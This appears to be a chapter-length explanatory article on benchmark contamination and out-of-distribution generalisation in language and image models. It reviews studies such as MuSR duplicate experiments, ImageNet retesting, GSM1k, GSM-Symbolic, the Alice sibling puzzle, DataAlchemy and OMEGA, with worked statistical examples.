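These checks don't measure how much contamination changed a score. A control benchmark tests a similar ability with different problems. If training raises the score on the target benchmark but not on the control, the improvement is probably specific to the target. Spiesberger's group tested this by deliberately adding duplicates to the training data. They used 250 murder mysteries from the benchmark MuSR, long stories in which the model has to work out which of two suspects is guilty. Their search had found no duplicates of these in Olmo 3's data, so they made some by writing new stories around the same facts. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries.

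| Fine-tuning data | Problems with duplicates | Other MuSR problems | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR problems whose duplicates it had never seen, so it had learned something about MuSR mysteries in general rather than recalling answers. Training on texts that only had similar embeddings did not have this effect. The researchers call the improvement shallow generalisation because scores on the control, TrueDetective, stayed about the same. But random guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. The gain within MuSR is well supported, but the claim that it went no further is much less certain.

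They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given problem. At that rate, duplicates of 125 MuSR problems make up 5% of the training examples. Models trained with these duplicates scored higher on the other 125 problems than models trained on clean data, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo 3 result is the weakest evidence, because the gap appeared only late in training and came partly from a fall in the clean model's score. This rate of duplication is realistic for a benchmark as heavily duplicated as MBPP, but not for MuSR.

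Results on the other benchmarks differed. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on the other MBPP problems from 46.4% to 53.6%, but it also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Because the control improved too, this is not shallow generalisation by the researchers' definition. The model may have learned something useful about programming, or the two benchmarks may be so alike that training for one also prepares the model for the other. A control has to test the same ability with sufficiently different problems, which may be hard to arrange for basic Python exercises.

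Spiesberger's group list as further limits that they searched one developer's data, used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and could not reproduce the conditions of a leading company's pretraining. They interpret their results to mean that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory". They also take seriously the objection that shallow generalisation may be good enough if developers can include every common task in the training data.

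Comparisons are harder to interpret when researchers don't control the training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did far better on the coding problems most similar to their pretraining data than on the least similar. The gaps ranged from 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may reflect difficulty, because common problems tend to be easy. Spiesberger's group found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

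### Contamination and overfitting

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (ICML 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into models' pretraining data. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about the same as those trained with none, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model scored close to zero.

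These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination. The near-zero scores show that the contaminated models had stored text and not methods, but they don't show what the same contamination would do to a model that already reasons well. The larger models in the MuSR experiments, which were fine-tuned on worked solutions, did learn from reworded problems.

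Recitation also became less reliable when models picked tokens more randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. Long solutions suffered most, because small chances of error add up over many tokens, as they do over many steps of reasoning.

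Contamination does not always cause overfitting, because having a few copies of a test set in the training data does not necessarily make a model's predictions on new data worse. For the largest model in these experiments, 10 copies were about 0.2% of the training text. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies. Even so, a single copy brought the loss on the test problems below the estimated minimum for uncontaminated models of any size. Such a loss cannot be used to measure how well a model performs on new problems, whether or not the model is overfitted.

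A model can also overfit when no test data has leaked into its training data, as the cubic did with its four points. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on held-out documents began to fall after about five passes over the training data, though accuracy on the training documents ended far higher. Testing the models on their training documents would have hidden the overfitting.

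## Retesting on new and altered problems

People who can't search a model's training data can still test the model on problems that weren't in it. If a benchmark score depends on remembered answers, it should fall on new problems written in the same way. Researchers can also keep the old problems and change the names, numbers or premises, which shows more about what the model's answers depend on. Both checks compare scores on two sets of problems. The comparison means little if one set is harder, and most disputes about the results are about whether it is.

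### Rebuilding two image tests

The first large check of this kind concerned image networks. By 2019, researchers had been comparing designs on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years. They didn't train on those photographs, but they kept the designs that scored well on them. Repeated many times, this selection can favour designs that suit the quirks of a particular test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new photographs from the same sources, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs.

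| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Older method (random features) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best network on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

In a test of 10,000 photographs, chance can shift accuracy by about one percentage point either way. The rest of any drop must come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the old and new photographs. A single model's scores can't separate these two causes, but comparing many models helps. The ranking of models hardly changed between the old and new tests, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy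 and some of their lead.

The best CIFAR-10 network's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's error did not quite double, so we can't conclude that better models are simply more robust. Recht's group sketch a statistical model that could explain both increases. Each photograph has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new photographs are harder by a fixed amount on average and vary as much in difficulty as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall equally for every network. It falls by 0.45 for both CIFAR-10 models in the table. Harder photographs would produce this result, but so would a penalty from test reuse that happened to affect every model equally.

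The group also found how photographs could unintentionally become harder to classify. Paid online workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the named object, and the group built three ImageNet tests that differed in how readily the workers had agreed that it did.

| How the group chose photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
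| To match the original test's range of agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three tests had correct labels, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which photographs were chosen, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks since AlexNet. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did not find the new photographs noticeably harder. The networks' weakness was therefore sensitivity to a slight distribution shift, and the old test's ranking of them was sound.

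### Why reusing a test did so little harm

There were good theoretical reasons to fear reusing a test. A contestant who knows nothing can score well on 1,000 yes-or-no questions if they may submit answers repeatedly and see each score. The contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote on each question. Each set now agrees with the answer key slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The expected score is about 79%, compared with 50% on new questions. Even 100 random sets would yield about 60%.

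In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that is harder to exploit. It reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Random answers rarely do, so a contestant who submits them learns almost nothing. Blum and Hardt tried the method on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle scores entries on a public part of the test data during a contest and decides the winner on a private part. The new method gave almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own, which suggests that few contestants had exploited the public scores. The top 50 entries tended to do slightly worse on the public part than on the private part.

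In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a physics contest in which the team leading the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and came eighth on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several contests with wide gaps between public and private scores, though such gaps can also arise when one part of the data is harder.

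Recht and colleagues offer two reasons why honest reuse is safer than the random-answer attack, though their data don't favour either. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, since they mostly build on designs that clearly improve the score. Networks trained in similar ways also make similar mistakes, so researchers have few truly different candidates to choose wrongly between.

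In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The image results fit that description. The scores did not carry over to new photographs, but the rankings did, and researchers need only a ranking to know which design to build on. Rankings are less reliable for language models. The image researchers all trained on the same photographs, so the test could influence their models only through design choices. Developers of language models choose their own training text, which may contain the test or a lot of practice for it. If one developer's text contains much more of this material than another's, the rankings can be wrong too.

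### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, without help from any language model, in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

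The researchers took unusual care to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and language models are worse with larger numbers, so the researchers discarded 170 problems to make the answers similar in size. Two models whose training data are older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though both were too weak for their scores to drop much.

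The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points for accuracies around 80% on tests of this size, so chance can't explain a drop that large. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral family also dropped, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. The models that lost most could still solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k, so remembered answers explain only a small part of its score.

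Contamination explains some of the drops. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned the text of GSM8K a higher probability, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores barely fell. Another model assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The researchers suspect that the system used to reward its steps had passed on information about the solutions. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

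Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model can solve such problems whether or not they were in its training data. If so, the lack of a drop shows that the old score is a fair estimate for new problems, but not that the training data were free of GSM8K problems.

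### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 old problems and 86% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) = 0.0145

or 1.45 points, so the drop of four points is about 2.8 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, chance would produce a difference that large about six times in a thousand. Now suppose the model gets 27 out of 30 on an old contest and 24 out of 30 on a new one. The drop is ten points, but the standard error is 9.1 points, so this is only about 1.1 standard errors.

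*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formula for error bars tends to make them much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred problems. For 27 against 24, the formula implies that chance would produce a difference this large about 27% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which tends to overestimate this probability, gives 47%.

Altered problems allow a more precise comparison than new ones because each can be paired with its original. Suppose the same 90% and 86% come from 1,000 problems and an altered version of each. The standard error of the drop then depends on how many pairs changed result. If 60 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss is 40 and its standard error is √(60 + 20), or 8.9, so the drop is about 4.5 standard errors. A paper that reports only the two percentages leaves out the counts needed for this calculation.

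None of these formulas can detect a difference in difficulty. With enough problems, even a trivial difference in difficulty gives a statistically significant drop.

### New contests and private tests

Mathematics contests supply free new problems every year. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues run MathArena, which tests models on contests soon after they take place. In *MathArena* (2025), they reported that many models did better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, by a wider margin than human contestants' results would predict. This suggests that problems from the older contest had contaminated the models' training data. But each year's two AIME papers contain only 30 problems in total, which is a small sample of mathematics even when a model is run several times on each problem to even out its randomness. A new contest problem can also have a semantic duplicate on the web, because people who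 set contests reuse ideas.

The alternative is to write problems and keep them private. Epoch AI does this for most of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of original problems by mathematicians. When Tier 4, the hardest level, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The model could not have learned the solutions from the web. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so the benchmark is less private for its models than for anyone else's. The best evidence on whether this access matters comes from the problems Epoch held back from OpenAI and the scores of other companies' models.

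Keeping the test problems private is also hard. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang's group had to send the problems to the companies' servers. The group held some problems back in case the companies trained on the rest.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether keeping a test private also keeps it useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score near the highest score yet reached, too close together for the test to distinguish them. By their measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Older benchmarks and those with fewer problems tended to be more saturated.

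The count of 29 also depends on a technical choice. The saturation index is

exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

where the gap is between the first and fifth models. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a test with n problems had only √n. Take a test of 1,000 problems on which the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. Their index is 0.89, which they class as high. With the ordinary standard error it is 0.03, which they class as low. The order of the 60 benchmarks changed little when they varied this choice, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same class.

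Leading models can all score near the top of a test because they have mastered its subject, so saturation isn't a sign of contamination. Keeping a test private can't prevent saturation or stop developers from training models on similar problems. It does make remembered answers less likely, so a high score on a private test is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on a public one.

### Changing names and numbers

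Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created GSM-Symbolic, the best-known altered benchmark, by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 tests of 100 problems. They also made a variant, GSM-NoOp, which adds to each problem a remark that does not affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 problems | Average over 50 new tests | Standard deviation of the 50 scores | With an irrelevant remark |
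|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh's group tested 25 models, and for 21 of them the original score was high compared with the new ones. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The group took this as support for the hypothesis that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

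Much of the debate since has been about whether the drops are real. The researchers tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma2-9b-it, the difference is 7.9 points and the standard error of the average is 3.0/√50, or 0.42, so the drop appears to be almost 19 standard errors. But the original score comes from a single test of 100 problems, so it would also vary by about three points. Measured against that variation, the drop is 2.6 standard deviations. For o1-preview it is 1.8, and for GPT-4o it is practically zero.

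Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised a related objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They argued for a test that gives both scores a margin of error, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops in score are not significant under that test's assumptions. Other researchers retested 20 open-weight models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly with the original prompts.

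Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original problems, which is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks because all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have convenient numbers, nearly every model would do better on them, contaminated or not. To generate enough altered versions, the researchers also widened the number ranges slightly, so fewer answers had one or two digits and more had three. They checked two models on bare sums and found them nearly perfect with up to four digits, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain a large drop, but it could explain a drop of two or three points. Zhang's group had discarded problems to avoid this difference in answer length.

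Some of the smaller models may still have had an advantage on the original problems. But the experiment gives little support for a general claim that language models fail when the numbers change, because GPT-4o and o1-mini did not. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, criticises people for still citing the 2024 results as if they described current models. Newer evidence on changed names comes from planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with random strings as with ordinary names.

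### Remarks that shouldn't matter

Adding an irrelevant remark to problems lowered every model's score in the study, by far too much to be chance. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The irrelevant remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark usually didn't help.

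Subtracting the small kiwis is a plain mistake, and it suggests that the model has learned to use every number in a problem. That shortcut usually works on the training distribution, because school problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use. Other altered problems are less clear, such as one that asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key includes the donated items and gives $60. The model left them out and answered $39, and a person might do the same, because "if" normally introduces a condition that matters. The wrong answers on GSM-NoOp therefore include both real errors and reasonable readings, and the score alone doesn't show how many there are of each. Asking people to solve the altered problems would help separate the two.

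Even careful researchers introduce faults when they alter problems. If 5% of the altered problems have a wrong answer key or no solution, every perfect model's score drops from 100% to 95%, which looks like a weakness that all models share.

### Changing the rules

Some alterations change a premise so that a familiar procedure gives the wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on what they called counterfactual tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. In ordinary arithmetic 48 + 35 is 83. In base 9 the method is the same except that one carries at nine, so the answer is 84. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether the models had understood each new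 rule.

The results suggest that the models had partly general methods but relied heavily on practice. It's less clear that this distinguishes them from people, most of whom would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. The wrong answers are more informative than the drop in accuracy. A model that keeps answering 83 is ignoring the rule, while one that gives 74 or 85 is trying to apply it and making mistakes. When Chen and colleagues told their small model to add before multiplying, it sometimes applied the new rule and sometimes ignored it.

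*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, applies the idea to harder mathematics. They took 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH and made two versions of each, a simple alteration that the original method can still solve and a hard one that it can't. For example, the largest value of x(10 − x) can be found by symmetry, and is 25, at x = 5. Changing the 10 to 12 would be a simple alteration. Requiring x to be at least 7 would be a hard one, because x = 5 is no longer allowed and the answer becomes 21.

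On the hard alterations, o1-mini dropped by 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9. With 279 problems in each set, the standard error is at most 4.2 points, so the drops are too large to be chance. Some of the decline must come from the added difficulty, since the researchers set out to make the problems harder. But they also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still worked, which is evidence of a learned routine however hard the new problem is. In the example, this would mean answering 25.

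### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tried to remove the difficulty problem with a puzzle so easy that small changes in its numbers can't matter. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

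Each model answered four versions of the problem with different small numbers, at least 30 times per version. GPT-4 got nearly every attempt right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly every attempt wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 attempts at each version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so the difference is too large to be chance. Someone who saw only GPT-4's average of 48% might think it was right about half the time on any version.

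When a control question asked how many girls there are in the family, models were reliably right, although the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, as in the original question. They could also count her siblings and say how many brothers her sister has. So they could handle the numbers, the addition and the family words. They seem to have failed at looking at the family from the brother's side, and whether they managed it depended on details that should not matter.

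Reasoning models did better, but their scores still varied considerably between versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on AIME 2024 but averaged 59% on a variant about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained to imitate it scored 73% on AIME and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. A score that close to zero looks more like a consistent misreading of the awkwardly worded puzzle than an unreliable method. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview from September 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025, averaged over 70% on three variants, and their scores varied only slightly. OpenAI keeps its training data private, and that data may have included similar puzzles.

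Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the original puzzle but did badly on a close variant with two named siblings. Nezhurina's group suspect that the original had leaked into Claude's training data. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on versions of the original, and it also scored high on the original and low on the variant. This shows that leakage can produce such a result, but not that it did so here, since the puzzle became public in May 2024 and Anthropic released the model in June.

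The puzzles show that some models could fail at a very easy problem while doing well on hard benchmarks. They can't show how common such failures are, because a few templates, however often they are repeated, are not a sample of easy problems. The researchers name this as the main limit of their approach. It is also easy to introduce mistakes when altering a problem. In the researchers' appendix, two extra versions of the variant with two siblings ask for the number of sisters, but the listed answers give the number of brothers. This may be only a misprint.

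### Which explanation a pattern supports

A single drop fits several explanations, so testers need to look at which models drop and what they answer instead.

| Result | Best-supported explanation | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model drops on new problems and the ranking stays the same | The new problems are harder | Whether people, or models whose training data are older than the benchmark, also do worse |
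| Some models drop and others of similar ability don't | Contamination or tuning raised some of the old scores | Whether the test is large enough to rule out chance |
| No model drops | The old scores hold for new problems of this kind | Whether scores are so near 100% that a drop could not show |
| Changing only the names lowers the score | The model relies on familiar wording | Whether the new names make the text harder to follow |
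| Changing the numbers lowers the score, and models often repeat the old answers | The model stored answers | Whether the old answer is also a natural mistake on the new problem |
| Changing a premise lowers the score, and the answers fit the old premise | The model follows a routine without checking that it applies | Whether the new wording is ambiguous |
| Scores swing widely between equivalent versions, over many attempts | The method depends on irrelevant details | Whether the swings appear in more than a few templates |

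## Testing outside the training distribution when the training data are known

Even a new problem may closely resemble one in a large model's training text, and outsiders usually can't check. Researchers can remove this doubt by training their own model on data they know completely. They can then choose test problems that fall outside the training distribution in a known way.

| What changes | In training | In the test |
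|---|---|---|
| Length | Three-digit sums | Ten-digit sums |
| Combination of steps | Addition and multiplication in separate problems | Both in one problem |
| Surroundings | Shortest routes through one city | Shortest routes through another |
| Format | "3 + 4 =" | "What do three and four make?" |
| Domain | Mathematics | Law |

A model may cope with one of these changes but not another, so anyone who says it can't reason outside its training data needs to say which change they mean. A test is unfair if the training data don't contain enough information to work out the right answers, as was the case with the car park receipts for short stays.

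### Letter strings and the "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a small artificial environment called DataAlchemy from the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. Its two main operations are rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (ABCD becomes NOPQ), and shifting, which moves the last letter to the front (ABCD becomes DABC). Each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

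The group trained small models from scratch on some combinations of operations and tested them on others.

| Training | Test | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 100% |
| The three other combinations | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| One order of rotating and shifting | The opposite order | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. They think the model follows the most similar chain from its training. Every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so rotating after a shift was a shortcut that always worked in training. A model that used it when asked to shift ABCD twice would correctly write DABC but then rotate it and answer QNOP instead of CDAB. In the last row, the order of the two operations doesn't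 affect the result. The model therefore got every answer right despite writing the wrong intermediate string, and scoring only the answers would have shown perfect transfer.

The models also failed when the length of the problem changed. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter problems right, and it tended to add or drop letters to reach the length it was trained on. Models trained on problems with two operations failed on problems with one or three.

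Some of the other tests were impossible to pass. If a model trains only on double shifts, it has no way to learn what the command for rotation means, so its score of zero on rotations isn't evidence about its reasoning. The same is true of letters that never occur in training. In the format tests, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. The changes that lowered performance were mostly to the letter string or the names of the operations, which can change the question itself. Changes to the rest of the prompt rarely mattered. The test with a new combination is fairer, since a model that had learned each operation separately could pass it, but training on three combinations did little to encourage such learning.

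The group also derive a limit on the error outside the training distribution:

error on the test distribution ≤ error on the training distribution + Λ × distance + sampling term

The distance measures how much the two distributions differ, Λ is a constant, and the sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. Because this is an upper limit, the error can grow with distance but doesn't have to. If a car park charges €1 per hour, a model that has learned this rule predicts the correct charge for a stay of any length.

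The default model had four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers, which gave it about 50,000 parameters in its layers. The smallest published GPT-2, whose design it follows, has 124 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues state that their findings extend to large pretrained models, but they don't test any. They varied the size of their own models in one experiment, on how quickly extra training repairs a failure, and found that size made little difference. In that experiment, new examples amounting to about 0.015% of the data were generally enough for a model to start handling an unseen combination of operations. The group call this a patch, but it could also mean that the model already had most of what it needed. Large language models are trained on far more operations, in far more combinations, than these models were. The results show that a model can write convincing steps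 while following a shortcut, but not how often large models do so.

### Shortest routes on new maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with a richer artificial task. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, they trained eight-layer Transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some streets blocked. The prompt gives a start and an end, and the model outputs compass directions such as "E S E E" without any intermediate reasoning. A route counts as correct only if no other route is shorter.

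The model first trained on random walks on all the maps, which taught it which places were next to each other. It then trained on shortest routes on just one map, with 2,000 places. Its training data therefore covered the layout of the test maps but included no shortest routes on them. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, an ICLR 2026 poster, compares this to a person who learns to walk the shortest routes in New York and can do the same in Paris once they have a map.

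On new maps, the models found more than 90% of routes that were no longer than those in training. They did much worse on longer routes, even on the map they had trained on. Two likely explanations are that a longer route has more chances to include a stretch the model can't solve, and that the model can't join stretches it can solve. To distinguish between them, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two parts of a length seen in training and tested the parts separately.

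| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 77% | 53% |
| Both parts right when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route right, among those with both parts right | 81% | 59% |

The model solved the separate parts nearly as often for the longer routes, so most of the decline came from joining them. It solved all the parts of 79.6% of the longer routes, and joined them correctly in 58.9% of those cases. It also got a further 6.1% of the longer routes right despite failing one of the parts, which brings the total to 53%. If it had joined the parts as reliably as it did for the shorter routes (81.1%), the total would have been about 71%.

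Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest raised the scores, but scores still fell as routes got longer. Adding slightly longer routes to the training data worked much better. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. A much larger share of routes with 22 or 24 steps helped little, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. The successful remedy needed only a small share of longer routes, but it worked by widening the training distribution, so the 30-step test routes were now shorter than some of the training routes.

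### Learning to reason from final answers

Tong's models had to answer immediately, so their failure on long routes doesn't show whether writing out steps would have helped. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in which the model can write out steps. The model sees the links of two chains, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, in scrambled order. Given a starting point, it has to name the end of the chain containing that point. Training rewards only a correct final answer.

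They prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve all such problems in a single step. A one-layer Transformer can solve them by writing down one link at a time. But it could also earn a high reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end.

Which method the model learns, if any, depends on the training problems. If a fixed share of them start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links forwards, a method that works from any starting point. The training time needed grows at most with the square of the chain's length. If every problem starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

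A simplified calculation shows why the easy problems matter. Suppose that at each step an untrained model follows the next link 70% of the time and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From three links away, it follows every link with probability 0.7³ = 0.34, so it gets the right answer 0.34 + 0.66/2 = 67% of the time. From 30 links away, it is right 50.001% of the time. If the model improves slightly and follows links 75% of the time, its success rate rises to 71% on the short problem but only to 50.009% on the long one. Rewards on long problems therefore carry almost no information about which steps were good.

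The proofs cover a simplified one-layer model that starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. To see whether the result holds more widely, the group trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty roughly reflects how much reasoning a problem needs.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
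|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on the hardest problems scored far lower than a model trained without any problems of that difficulty, even though the test matched the first model's training distribution. Its low score reflects a failure to learn the task. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the model needed a range of difficulties.

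Writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise even modestly, such as from difficulty 10 to 15. In the nested arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model that wrote every step in one growing text did no better than guessing on longer problems. Written steps let a model apply the same rule repeatedly, but it still has to learn the right rule in training.

### Three kinds of generalisation in mathematics

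Most developers start from an existing model, whose pretraining data they may not know. In that case, they know only the data they added in further training. They can be sure that a test falls outside the added data, but not that it also falls outside the pretraining data.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used this approach with 40 computer-generated types of mathematics problem. They distinguish three kinds of generalisation, adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

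- Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder case. A model that has counted rectangles inside an octagon has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional generalisation combines skills that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- Transformative generalisation requires a different method. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. The test asks for the words of length n from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. The quick solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times.

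The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Exploratory generalisation improved most, but unevenly. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 at a higher level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On common-factor problems, accuracy at the highest level stayed at 3% even when training covered the four levels below it.

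Compositional generalisation was weaker. The model often reached about 70% or more on the separate skills, but it usually improved little on problems that combined them. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points. This may be partly because the combined problems are harder. A model that applies each of two skills correctly 70% of the time would get both right only 49% of the time if its errors were independent. Training another copy of the model on the combined problems would show how hard they are to learn.

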